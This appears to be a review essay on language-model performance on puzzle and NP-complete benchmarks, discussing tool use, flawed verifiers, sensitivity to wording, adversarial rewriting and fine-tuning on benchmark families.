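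Lawsen then argued that models stop early by choice, and quoted one model's output, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct. This small test shows that the models could state the method, but they could have passed by recalling a program, because programs for this puzzle are a stock textbook example.

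Lawrence Chan reproduced part of the experiment and found better evidence that models stop early. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Chan reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through it. This would explain why the models used fewer tokens on larger puzzles. Chan adds that failing to carry out hundreds of steps by hand is different from being unable to reason, since a person faced with 1,023 moves would also sensibly write a script.

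Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of their paper. They dropped Tower of Hanoi problems with more than twelve disks and River Crossing problems with more than five pairs, and noted that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first error came around move 40 of 255, which is much too early for the output limit to matter.

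An early error rules out truncation, but it is also likely if the model wrote the list without working through it. That explanation fits the larger puzzles in Chan's reproduction better than those with seven or eight disks, where accuracy had already begun to fall.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reliability per move apparently fell as the number of disks rose, so errors accumulating at a constant rate don't fully explain the curve either. The model was almost perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If its error rate had been high enough to produce a first mistake around move 40, it would have completed those 31 moves less than half the time.

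Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random choices during writing caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It then failed completely at eight disks, where its accuracy had been 18%. The change was much greater in Blocks World, where R1 collapsed at 4 blocks without randomness and only at 30 with it. Random choices therefore didn't cause the collapse, though a model can still make bookkeeping mistakes without them. The Blocks World result also shows that a single setting can move the point of collapse a long way, so it is hard to treat that point as a fixed limit of the model.

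Later tests removed the pressure to write one long answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each batch starting where the last had ended. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled from four disks and often moved back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answers were cut off in another test, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. The Tower of Hanoi failures of that period were therefore at least partly real failures to carry out a long procedure.

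Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results on River Crossing when they used puzzles that had solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. That version can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where pairs can't always travel together and few sequences of moves are safe.

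## Results when models can run code and solvers

Some benchmarks let models write programs and call solvers, which can make a large difference. For example, GPT-4 Turbo got nearly all of Hazra and colleagues' restaurant puzzles right when the solver MiniSAT did the searching.

A model that uses a solver has to translate the problem instead of solving it itself. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* points out that SAT solvers are very efficient but accept only problems written in a formal language. *SAT-RL* (2026) divides a translated problem into four parts: a background theory such as whole-number arithmetic, a list of variables, the constraints on them, and the question to answer. If the model gets one constraint wrong, the solver will return a correct answer to a different problem from the one posed.

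### One question, from prompt to submission

A Costas array of order 10 has ten marks on a 10-by-10 grid, one in each row and column. No two pairs of marks may be the same distance apart in the same direction. To give this problem to a solver, a model could use ten variables, each giving the row of the mark in one column. The ten values must all be different. The nine row differences between marks one column apart must also all be different, as must the row differences between marks two columns apart, and so on up to eight columns apart. These nine "all different" conditions describe the whole problem.

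*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own search in Python. The program first tested two arrays that the model half remembered from the literature. Neither is valid. The first has rows 7, 5, 3 in neighbouring columns, which repeats a step of two rows down. The program then placed one mark at a time, backing up whenever a difference repeated, and found the array 0, 1, 3, 7, 4, 9, 8, 6, 2, 5 in about 35 milliseconds. The model ran a second program to check all 45 pairs of marks, then submitted the array.

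### Scores with and without tools

The MathConstraint benchmark, released in May 2026, has 329 instances of 39 problem types, including cliques, graph colouring, Latin squares and tournament schedules. Unlike NPPC, it includes instances with no solution (101 of the 329), so the model must either give a solution or state that none exists.

Pati and colleagues tested twelve models on every instance, once without tools and once with them. When tools were allowed, a model could run Python for up to eight rounds, with several SAT solvers and Z3 installed. Each program could run for at most 60 seconds. The last column of the table counts only correct answers that took four rounds or fewer.

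| Model | No tools | Up to eight rounds | Correct within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% | 70.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | 28.9% |
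| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | 23.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

Pati and colleagues report an average gain of 28 points for the six models they class as frontier: GPT-5.5, Grok, and the two models each from Anthropic and Google. Across all twelve models, the average gain is about 20 points. Sonnet gained the most and moved from eleventh place to fourth. It had no budget for extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort, so Sonnet scored its 18.5% with comparatively little reasoning. Pati and colleagues suggest that tools can partly replace extended reasoning.

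Tools also helped Opus stay within the output limit, which was 16,384 tokens for every model. Without tools, 128 of its 329 answers failed because of their length, more than twice as many as failed because they were wrong. With tools, only four were too long. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap between the results with and without tools.

The DeepSeek models failed in new ways when given tools. V4 Pro ran out of rounds on 57 questions and gave unreadable answers to 27. On an easier set of 266 questions, it scored 83% without tools and 72% with them.

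### What a smaller tool budget costs

Pati and colleagues went back over the recorded runs, which had a limit of eight rounds, and counted the correct answers that had come within four. By this count, Sonnet's score drops 37 points, the most of any model. They didn't run the models again with a four-round limit.

This exaggerates the loss, as Pati and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody had told the models that there was a limit. A model told it had four rounds could skip some exploring and checking. In the Costas run, for instance, the first program found the solution and the second only confirmed it. GPT-5.5's replayed score of 63.2% is even below its 66.9% without tools, which it could presumably have matched by ignoring the tools. The replay does show that most successes took several rounds of writing and correcting programs.

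GPT-5.5's first place depended on a scoring rule. Models were supposed to submit their answers through a special call, but GPT-5.5 didn't do so on 88 questions. For those questions, the evaluation program read the model's last message instead and found 67 correct answers. If those 67 had counted as wrong, GPT-5.5 would have placed third.

### Saying that a solution exists

The benchmark also records how often a model correctly labels a question "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", even if its solution is wrong. Without tools, Sonnet gave the right label on 72.0% of the questions but a fully correct answer on only 18.5%. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap and conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one.

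Sonnet's results are weak evidence that models can recognise solvable instances more often than they can solve them. About 69% of the instances have solutions, so a model that always answered "satisfiable" would get 69% of the verdicts right. Sonnet came close to doing this, giving the right verdict on about 96% of the solvable instances but only 17% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5's results are better evidence, because it recognised about 80% of the solvable instances and 77% of the impossible ones, yet produced an acceptable solution for only 62% of the solvable ones.

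With tools, Sonnet's gap shrank from 53 points to 21, but GPT-5.5's grew slightly and Grok's rose from 10 to 17. These results only partly support the claim by Pati and colleagues that tools close the gap.

A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 30.7%, because the verifier doesn't require proof of impossibility. Such answers account for nearly all of Llama's 31.9% with tools. Llama got 96% of the impossible instances right and only 4% of the solvable ones, so its 23-point gain came almost entirely from answering "unsatisfiable" more often. Half of its programs relied on NetworkX, a graph library not listed as installed, so many of them probably failed to run.

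Reporting results separately for the two kinds of instance would expose this. When tools are available, a stricter test could also require a proof that no solution exists. Many SAT solvers can write such a proof for another program to check, though it may be very long.

### Correct verdicts, rejected solutions

With tools, all six frontier models gave the right verdict on every graph-colouring question. But the verifier accepted only 23% to 32% of their answers, including one to three of the 18 colourings each model should have supplied. This is odd because a solver normally proves that a colouring exists by finding one.

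The models may have copied the colourings wrongly, but the verifier may also have rejected valid ones. It adds the submitted answer to the solver's description of the problem and solves that again. Such descriptions often include extra rules to avoid searching through equivalent solutions. If one rule says the first node must have the first colour, a valid colouring that gives that node a different colour will fail. Pati and colleagues had to switch off a filter for some other graph problems because it rejected valid graphs. GPT-5.5 also did better on colouring without tools, which fits this explanation because anyone colouring by hand is likely to give the first node the first colour.

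The results for all-interval series look suspicious too. The task is to order the numbers from 0 to n−1 so that the gaps between neighbours are all different. The zigzag 0, n−1, 1, n−2 and so on is a solution for every n, yet each of the six frontier models had exactly one of five answers accepted, both with tools and without.

In one printed case from the easier set, the verifier rejected a correct answer. The question fixed some values in advance, and DeepSeek V4 Flash returned the right list in the format the prompt specified, but the verifier required each value to be labelled with its variable's name. Across the easier set, GPT-5.5 with tools solved 98% of the ordinary solvable instances but only 83% of those with some values already filled in, although filling in values should, if anything, make a problem easier.

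The verifier rejected 44 solutions from GPT-5.5 with tools. Of these, 25 were for colouring, all-interval series and dividing numbers into groups with equal sums, three problems on which all of the model's verdicts were correct. If those 25 solutions were valid, the model's score in the main results would be 88% instead of 81%. Checking every edge directly would show whether the colouring solutions are valid.

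### Choosing questions that models fail

MathConstraint is meant to stay difficult by running its generator again at harder settings as models improve. The 266 easier questions came from the first round and the 329 main ones from the second. Each set is fixed and public so that later models can be tested on the same questions, but this brings back the risk of contamination until the next round.

A question enters the main set only if at least one of the six frontier models fails it. This rule itself lowers those models' scores. For example, if each model independently solved 90% of the candidate questions, all six would succeed on 53% of the questions, which the rule would discard. Each model would then score 79% on the rest.

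However, the rule probably doesn't explain most of the drop between the two sets. Without tools, the six models used for selection fell from an average of 82% to 44%. Qwen3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and the two DeepSeek models, which weren't used for selection, fell slightly further, from 79% to 39%. Models often fail the same questions, so the rule may have lowered these four models' scores too, but the new questions also took conventional solvers longer, with the median time rising from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

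If the questions were selected using runs without tools, the selection would also exaggerate the benefit of tools, because it favours questions that some model failed in those runs.

### Do tools defeat an NP-complete benchmark?

Yang and colleagues argue that tools can't trivially solve their benchmark, NPPC, because no known tool solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. They expect tools to raise scores but didn't test this, which they list as a limitation. Their argument is sound for inputs that grow without limit, but the published levels stop at sizes that ordinary programs handle easily.

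At level 10, the three-colouring graphs have 30 nodes and 80 edges. The translation used earlier for the five-node graph would turn each graph into 90 true-or-false statements and 270 conditions, which is a tiny problem for a SAT solver. The bandwidth problem has eight nodes, so a program can try all 40,320 orders. The level-10 3-SAT formulas need almost no search, and a short program can find the vertex covers.

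MathConstraint is a more direct test because it includes several NP-complete problems. On its 26 clique questions, tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 73% to 100%, Opus's from 54% to 100% and Flash-Lite's from 19% to 100%. Fifteen of these questions required a clique as the answer, so guessing "unsatisfiable" can't explain the result. All six frontier models also scored 100% with tools on independent set and vertex cover, but 26 of those 27 instances are unsatisfiable, so these scores are less informative.

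NPPC could use larger instances in response, but its 3-SAT formulas would also need many more clauses per variable, because formulas with one clause per variable stay easy at any size. They would need enough variables for the solver to run out of time, too. NPPC could still mark answers to such questions, since solutions are quick to check and every instance is guaranteed to have one. MathConstraint could not use instances this hard, because it drops any that its reference solver can't settle within an hour.

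Some large instances may stay difficult with tools simply because of their length. In the longest superstring questions, for example, a model that has to type all the strings into its program may run out of space before any search begins. An evaluator can avoid this by supplying the instance as a file.

Removing the solver libraries but allowing Python wouldn't make problems of these sizes hard again, as the Costas run shows. Given enough time, a model can even write a serious solver itself. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote one from scratch for a single branch of logic. The solver solved nearly as many test problems as Z3, but the agent needed a careful testing set-up and human help with producing proofs.

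A question's difficulty for a solver is also a weak predictor of its difficulty for a model. In MathConstraint, the correlation between solver time and model accuracy was only about −0.15, with or without tools. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compares two kinds of formula with about 60 variables, where one kind caused solvers 32 to 227 times as many conflicts as the other. Llama 3.3 was less accurate on the kind that was harder for solvers (18% against 38%), but Llama 4 was more accurate on it (53% against 22%). This supports Yang and colleagues' view that solvers are a poor guide to what models find hard. All six solvers tested still agreed on every answer, so even the harder kind was well within their capabilities.

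### What each condition measures

Without tools, a model's score measures how well it can carry out a long search in text without losing track, within a given output limit. When a solver does the searching, the model still has to state the problem correctly, get a program to work and report the result. Its score then depends much less on the number of possible solutions than on whether it misreads a constraint or formats the answer badly.

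Testing a model on the same questions with and without tools helps show why it fails. Sonnet scored low without tools and high with them, which suggests that it understood most of the questions but couldn't work through them by hand. V4 Pro's scores don't support a similar inference, because so many of its failures with tools came from the interface.

Neither condition shows directly that a model has a general method, since a program written for one graph may work only on that graph. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for a general method by asking models to write one program for each of 100 problems and running each program on many instances, 4,577 in total. Some of the problems are classics, so a model may have recalled a known program, but a program that works on dozens of instances of different sizes is a general method even if the model recalled it.

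The table gives the share of instances that the programs solved correctly within 256 seconds. OR-Tools is an open-source library that includes a constraint solver.

| Model | Own search in Python | Python with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 44% |

The solver also made wrong answers rarer. Of the answers DeepSeek's programs returned, 39% were wrong when the model wrote its own search and 16% were wrong when it used OR-Tools. Asking for faster programs made the typical program only 3% to 12% faster and cut DeepSeek's score with OR-Tools from 44% to 37%. Wang and colleagues traced such losses to risky shortcuts, for example adding limits to the search without checking that a solution could still satisfy them.

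## Familiar wording and the boundary between easy and hard problems

NPPC's prompts name and define each problem, so its scores can't show whether a model would recognise the same problem in an unfamiliar description. Researchers can test whether models depend on textbook wording by describing the same instance differently, or by keeping the setting and changing the problem slightly so that an easy problem becomes a hard one.

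### One instance, eight descriptions

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) introduces EHOP, a dataset that presents the same instances of graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem in textbook form and in three everyday versions. In the everyday versions of graph colouring, a teacher splits students into groups so that no two friends are together, a host invites former partners to different birthday parties, or an organiser gives taekwondo opponents separate warm-up rooms.

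Each of these four versions also has an inverted form, which reverses the rule. In inverted colouring, two nodes may share a colour only if an edge joins them. To keep the correct answer the same, Duchnowski and colleagues also remove every existing edge and join every pair of nodes that had none. In inverted knapsack, the task is to choose the least valuable set of items that reaches a minimum weight, which is the set left behind in the original.

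The instances are small, with 4 to 9 nodes or cities, or 4 to 24 items. The table gives the share of randomly generated instances that each model solved optimally without a solver. The prompt included one worked example for GPT-4o and none for DeepSeek-R1.

| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday (average of three) | Inverted textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 1% |
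| Graph colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 97% | 38% |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o | 37% | 28% | 28% |
| Travelling salesman | DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 23% | 28% |

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models often recite solutions when they appear to reason, and that even reasoning models lack a robust method. The everyday versions are the best test of this because they keep the rules unchanged. Their effect is mostly modest. GPT-4o lost 2 to 9 points, and R1 lost 12 points on the travelling salesman problem but almost nothing on the other two problems. But Llama 3.1 lost about 20 points on colouring.

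Some of this loss may be due to longer problem statements. Duchnowski and colleagues rule this out, but by their own counts, describing a graph with 18 edges takes 240 words in textbook form and 387 in the party version.

The biggest losses come from inverted colouring, which changes more than the wording. With nine nodes, a solver has to work out which of the 36 pairs are not joined before the usual method applies. Only about 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted questions would have been right for the ordinary problem, so simply overlooking the changed rule doesn't explain most of its errors. R1's output often stated that the question was not the textbook one. But R1 was limited to about 10,000 tokens, and it ran out before reaching an answer in 93 of 100 failed attempts that Duchnowski and colleagues read. Its 38% may therefore reflect the token limit as much as the unfamiliar rule.

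Wording can matter even when a solver does the searching. When GPT-4o wrote code for the solver Gurobi, it scored 56% on the textbook version of the colouring problem and 12% on the everyday versions. Gurobi did the same search in both cases, so the difference must come from translating the question into code. But Llama's score with the solver rose from 14% on the textbook version to 35% on the everyday ones, and R1's rose from 91% to 97%. Telling the models which textbook problem a question resembled seldom eliminated the difference, so failing to recognise the problem can't be the whole explanation.

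A second set contains only instances that a simple greedy method gets wrong. On its knapsack questions, GPT-4o scored 15% on the textbook version, 24% on the everyday versions and 39% on the inverted version. Choosing instances by how one method performs can thus reverse the apparent effect of wording, perhaps because textbook wording encourages the greedy method, which fails on these instances.

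In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) treats EHOP as a test outside the models' training domain and takes the results as evidence that models rely more on pattern recognition than on general reasoning. Lappin also notes that nobody gave the questions to people. People might well find the inverted versions harder too.

### Stories that help and stories that mislead

Retelling a problem as a story can also raise scores. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) turned programming problems into stories before asking 11 models to solve them. With the stories, GPT-4.1-mini solved 51% of competition problems from the site Codeforces within ten attempts, up from 39%.

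However, these stories may have contained hints, because the model that wrote each one first chose a suitable type of algorithm and fitted the story to it. Half of the ten attempts also included the original question. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories for the open models, which gained about 6 points on average on LiveCodeBench. When three of the open models wrote the stories instead, the average gain was 3 points or less.

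*When Words Change the Model* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2025) found that language models were much less accurate at translating well-known problems into a solver's language when the descriptions were changed. The study tested GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on 11 puzzles and planning problems. Claude 4 translated all 11 correctly from the original descriptions and 8 after a change of setting. When misleading remarks were added as well, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, translated 5 correctly.

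The models had no trouble with Sudoku retold as a puzzle about queens in different garments. They went wrong when the text also asked them to maximise the number of garments on the board, because they treated the puzzle as an optimisation problem, which is what the added sentence requested. A change of setting can also introduce ambiguity. When a problem about producing cars became one about knapsacks, all three models missed that each type had its own required number. The new text asks for "a certain number of different knapsacks", which doesn't make this clear.

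Familiar wording can also lead a model to use a method that no longer fits the problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a test with well-known riddles altered to remove the trick. Nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. On average, they still looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles, although Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adjusted. In mathematics, an equally small change can turn a problem in P into an NP-complete one.

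### Twelve pairs across the boundary

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2NPCBench, a benchmark built around such changes. It has 12 pairs of problems, each made up of an NP-complete problem and a related problem in P with the same setting. For each of 2,114 problem statements, a model writes one Python program, which must pass every test. The table gives the average scores of 12 models.

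| NP-complete problem | Relative in P | Score, NP-complete | Score, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring with three colours | Two colours | 40.0% | 74.7% |
| Satisfiability with three literals per clause | Two literals | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| Matching things in threes | In twos | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Clique or independent set in any graph | In graphs of overlapping intervals | 51.3% | 84.3% |
| Cheapest tree joining some of the nodes | All of the nodes | 32.8% | 68.3% |
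| Scheduling jobs that each have their own machine order | Two machines in a fixed order | 28.6% | 73.6% |
| Covering every element exactly once with sets of three | Sets of two | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordering the nodes of any graph to keep edges short | Of a tree | 20.1% | 45.5% |
| Sending several goods through one network | One type of goods | 33.7% | 54.3% |
| Colouring edges when every node has three | In graphs that two colours can colour | 24.2% | 26.7% |
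| Cutting three or more nodes off from one another | Two nodes | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Scheduling tasks in a required order on several machines | One machine | 36.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | | 35.4% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 68.4% on the NP-complete side and 94.4% on the other. All 12 models averaged lower on the NP-complete side. Scores were also lower on that side in 137 of the 144 combinations of a model and a pair.

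Pairing is a much better design than *NPHardEval*'s comparison of classes, in which the tasks and answer formats changed along with the class. But class still isn't the only difference between paired problems. Edge colouring in two-colourable graphs is in P and a solution always exists, but models scored only 26.7% on it. The standard method recolours edges along alternating paths, which is awkward to program. Scheduling on one machine takes only a simple sort, and models scored 78.6% on it.

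### What the class gap measures

A model that fully understood both problems in a pair could still score lower on the NP-complete one. Some of the three-colouring tests use graphs of up to about 1,200 nodes, built around a hidden colouring that Sayeedi and colleagues call infeasible to find by search. A correct program that is too slow on even one large graph fails the whole question, whereas the ordinary two-colouring method is fast at that size. Some programs evidently do pass their tests, since models solved 40% of the three-colouring statements.

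When Sayeedi and colleagues raised the time limit for the NP-complete problems from 1 to 10 seconds, the average score rose from 28.5% to 31.9%. They infer that most failures come from wrong or broken programs rather than slow ones. This argument is weak on its own, because a search whose running time doubles with each extra node can handle only about three more nodes in ten times the time.

Their records of failed tests are better evidence. On the NP-complete problems, 23% of failed tests ran out of time, 33% produced a wrong answer and 44% crashed. The split between crashes and wrong answers is an estimate from a rerun of 300 failures. Nearly half of the crashes, or about a fifth of all failed tests on these problems, were syntax or indentation errors that kept Python from starting the program. These errors came from code that was cut off or had prose mixed into it. Another 27% of the crashes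 came from misreading the input format.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose a correct method for ordering the nodes of a graph, but its program crashed because it needed a table with about 10^15 entries. Failures like this lower the score without showing whether the model correctly classified the problem as easy or hard.

Llama-4-Scout made a more revealing mistake on a question that required whole-number amounts of several goods. Its program tried to solve the version that allows fractions, which is in P. The benchmark should expose this kind of confusion, but its failure categories don't separate it from other errors. Counting how often a program uses a method for the easy version on the hard one, or the reverse, would test understanding of the boundary much more directly than the overall score does.

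The prompts also differ, since only the NP-complete statements include a strict note about time limits and ask for the fastest correct algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking for faster programs made some models less accurate, so this note may account for part of the gap. Scoring small instances separately would also help, since any correct search should finish on those. P2NPCBench does grade its small tests separately, but its main score requires a program to pass the large ones too.

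### Rewriting until models fail

P2NPCBench does not state its problems in textbook form. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each statement for up to ten rounds, while a panel of four other models tried to solve each version. After each round, another model looked for the shortcut that the successful panel members had used, so that the next version could remove it.

Automatic checks tested whether the original solution still worked, and a language model graded each version for clarity and faithfulness. Human reviewers read a sample of 480 statements and found 20 unfaithful, which Sayeedi and colleagues removed. If the rate was the same among the statements that no human read, about 70 unfaithful ones remain.

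The 12 models' average score on problems in P fell from 86.0% with the original statements to 56.4% with the last rewritten versions. On NP-complete problems, it fell from 61.4% to 41.9%, so the gap between the classes narrowed from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original gap reflected the models' familiarity with textbook phrasing. They conclude that models often recognise familiar problems instead of reasoning about their structure.

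The narrowing doesn't show this, because both sides lost about a third of their original score. The P side lost more points mainly because it started higher. It also went through more rounds of rewriting (6.62 on average, against 4.96), so the two sides lost similar amounts per round, 4.5 and 3.9 points.

The figures for NP-complete problems are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy fell as the problems were rewritten, to 41.9% on the last versions, yet the average over all versions is even lower, at 35.4%. Different weighting or time limits might explain this. The gap between the classes is 14.5 points on the last versions and 28.4 over all versions, so its size is uncertain until the discrepancy is explained.

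The rewriting did more than remove familiar phrases. Some versions state numerical limits indirectly, give the goal after the constraints, or add conditions that don't affect the answer. Others make an easy problem seem to need advanced methods. These changes would make a question harder even for a reader who had never seen the textbook version, so the drop can't all be due to models failing to recall that version.

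The procedure itself also causes part of the drop, because rewriting continued until every panel member had failed at least once or ten rounds had been completed. A model that fails 30% of all versions of a question, for reasons unrelated to familiar wording, has a 97% chance of failing at least one of ten versions if its failures are independent. The procedure would count that failure as a success for the rewriting.

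*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that a test filtered against one model may overstate the difficulty for that model. None of the 12 scored models was on the panel, which reduces this problem. But some are close relatives of panel members, and different models may fail on the same kinds of wording.

Sayeedi and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, which they had not used for the rewriting. It scored 87% on the problems in P and 37% on the NP-complete ones, so the gap between the two classes isn't limited to the panel. But they don't report its score on the original statements, so we can't tell from its result how much of the drop from rewriting would also occur in a new model.

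Still, 87% is high for a model that supposedly depends on textbook wording, and the four panel members scored only 61% to 80% on the P side. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Gemini models tested averaged between 90% and 94% on that side across all versions. Even if these three would have solved every problem in its original wording, rewriting lowered their scores by less than ten points on average. The strongest models usually found a fast algorithm when a problem was described in an unfamiliar way, so the conclusion about recognition fits the weaker models better.

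Recognising a disguised problem can itself take reasoning. In the tests in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 3.1 worked out in more than a dozen cases that a set of logical formulas was a graph-colouring problem, and then solved it as one. The formulas did not refer to colours, so the model had to identify the underlying structure before it could use what it knew. Looking for a familiar problem has limits as a general method because, as Duchnowski and colleagues point out, many practical problems are not a single textbook problem in disguise.

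### A fairer control

A fairer test would add neutral rewrites. For every statement rewritten to make the panel fail, the same model would write another of equal length, with the same number of rounds and the same checks, but without being told which models had failed. The drop in scores on the neutral rewrites would measure the effect of unfamiliar wording. Any further drop on the adversarial rewrites would come from the deliberate traps and from selecting versions that the panel failed.

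Such a control can substantially change a conclusion, as a medical study shows. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the first result is not by itself evidence of sensitivity to gender. For their main comparisons, they matched the amount of text changed in the two kinds of edit.

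Rewrites meant to be neutral also need checking, because they may lower performance themselves. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) paraphrased models' earlier reasoning, keeping it within 10% of the original length, and successes still fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. Comparing deliberate rewrites against a control that damages the text would make them look less harmful than they are.

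Testers who reword questions should count the answers that improve as well as those that get worse. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing affects performance in both directions, and argues that what looks like contamination may partly be sensitivity to wording. If a model has no special familiarity with the original text, neutral rewording should produce about as many gains as losses. A net loss across many questions would therefore be better evidence of recall than losses counted alone, especially if the model did not help reword the questions.

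## Training on the tested problem families

Using new graphs for every question makes memorised answers useless, but a model trained on graphs from one program can still learn how those graphs tend to look, how large they are and how to write the answer. A test made with the same program can't distinguish skill specific to those graphs from general skill.

Suppose a developer trains a model on vertex cover questions from a program that picks 20 of 40 nodes as the cover, then draws 300 edges at random from the possible edges that touch it. Nodes in the cover end up with about 20 edges each, and the others with about 10. The model can learn to rank the nodes by edge count, take the top 20, and swap a node or two if some edge is still uncovered. That should work on most of the program's graphs, however many it generates.

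In a ring of 40 nodes, taking every second node covers all the edges, as a person would soon notice. But every node has two edges, so ranking nodes by their number of edges doesn't help, and the model may fail on a question much easier than those it was trained on. It may also have learned always to list half the nodes and never to answer that no cover exists, because the program never required anything else.

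### NPHardEval's attempt to defeat itself

In 2023 *NPHardEval* tried to raise models' scores on its own benchmark by training them on past versions of it. The study created five versions of equal difficulty and fine-tuned three models, Phi-2, Mistral-7b and Qwen-14b, on one to five versions in turn. Fine-tuning here means further training to reproduce given answers. The training data contained questions and correct answers, but no worked reasoning.

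They then tested the models on new questions at levels 1 to 10, the same sizes as in training, and at levels 11 to 20. The table gives each model's weighted accuracy before fine-tuning and its average over the five fine-tuned stages.

| Task | Levels | Qwen-14b | Mistral-7b | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a sorted list | 1–10 | 0.71 → 0.98 | 0.15 → 0.94 | 0.19 → 0.97 |
| Searching a sorted list | 11–20 | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.03 → 0.65 | 0.07 → 0.52 |
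| Edit distance | 1–10 | 0.27 → 0.47 | 0.06 → 0.43 | 0.01 → 0.27 |
| Edit distance | 11–20 | 0.04 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Shortest path | 1–10 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.16 |
| Shortest path | 11–20 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.02 |
| Colouring, true or false | 1–10 | 0.56 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.00 | 0.12 → 0.00 |
| Routes, true or false | 1–10 | 0.42 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.00 |

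On list searching, much of the improvement extended to longer lists. On edit distance, Mistral-7b and Phi-2 improved considerably on problems of the sizes used in training but hardly at all on larger ones, which is consistent with specialisation.

The shortest-path results are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on all five versions, Qwen-14b reached 0.404 at levels 1 to 10, which *NPHardEval* calls comparable to GPT-4, although GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.629. At levels 11 to 20, Qwen-14b and Phi-2 got worse with fine-tuning. But before any fine-tuning, both had scored higher on these larger graphs than on the smaller ones, so something other than size was affecting their scores.

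The fine-tuned models' scores of zero don't support *NPHardEval*'s conclusion that NP-complete problems are inherently difficult to hack by fine-tuning. Blind guessing would score about half on a balanced set, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the models had stopped giving answers the verifier could read.

The attempt was also weak because it used small models, made only one pass through the data and gave the models no reasoning to imitate. Fine-tuning helped on only one NP-hard task, writing out a colouring, where Qwen-14b's score rose from 0.024 to 0.249 after two versions and fell back to 0.022 after the third.

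### Worked examples at the wrong level

Models can also pick up patterns from examples in the prompt. In another experiment, the *NPHardEval* team gave 12 models five solved examples that ranged from five levels easier than the question to five levels harder. The tasks were list searching and edit distance. (Phi-2 and Phi-1.5's apparent guessing on edit distance came from this experiment.)

The proprietary models' scores varied little with the level of the examples, and *NPHardEval* infers that the models were learning the algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on list searching don't support that inference. It scored 1.00 with no examples, so examples couldn't raise its score, and it scored between 0.98 and 1.00 with examples of every level. Claude 2's results are better evidence, since examples of any level raised its score from 0.45 to between 0.58 and 0.77. But some of that gain came from better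 formatting, because the share of its answers that the verifier couldn't read fell from 26% to 8% or less.

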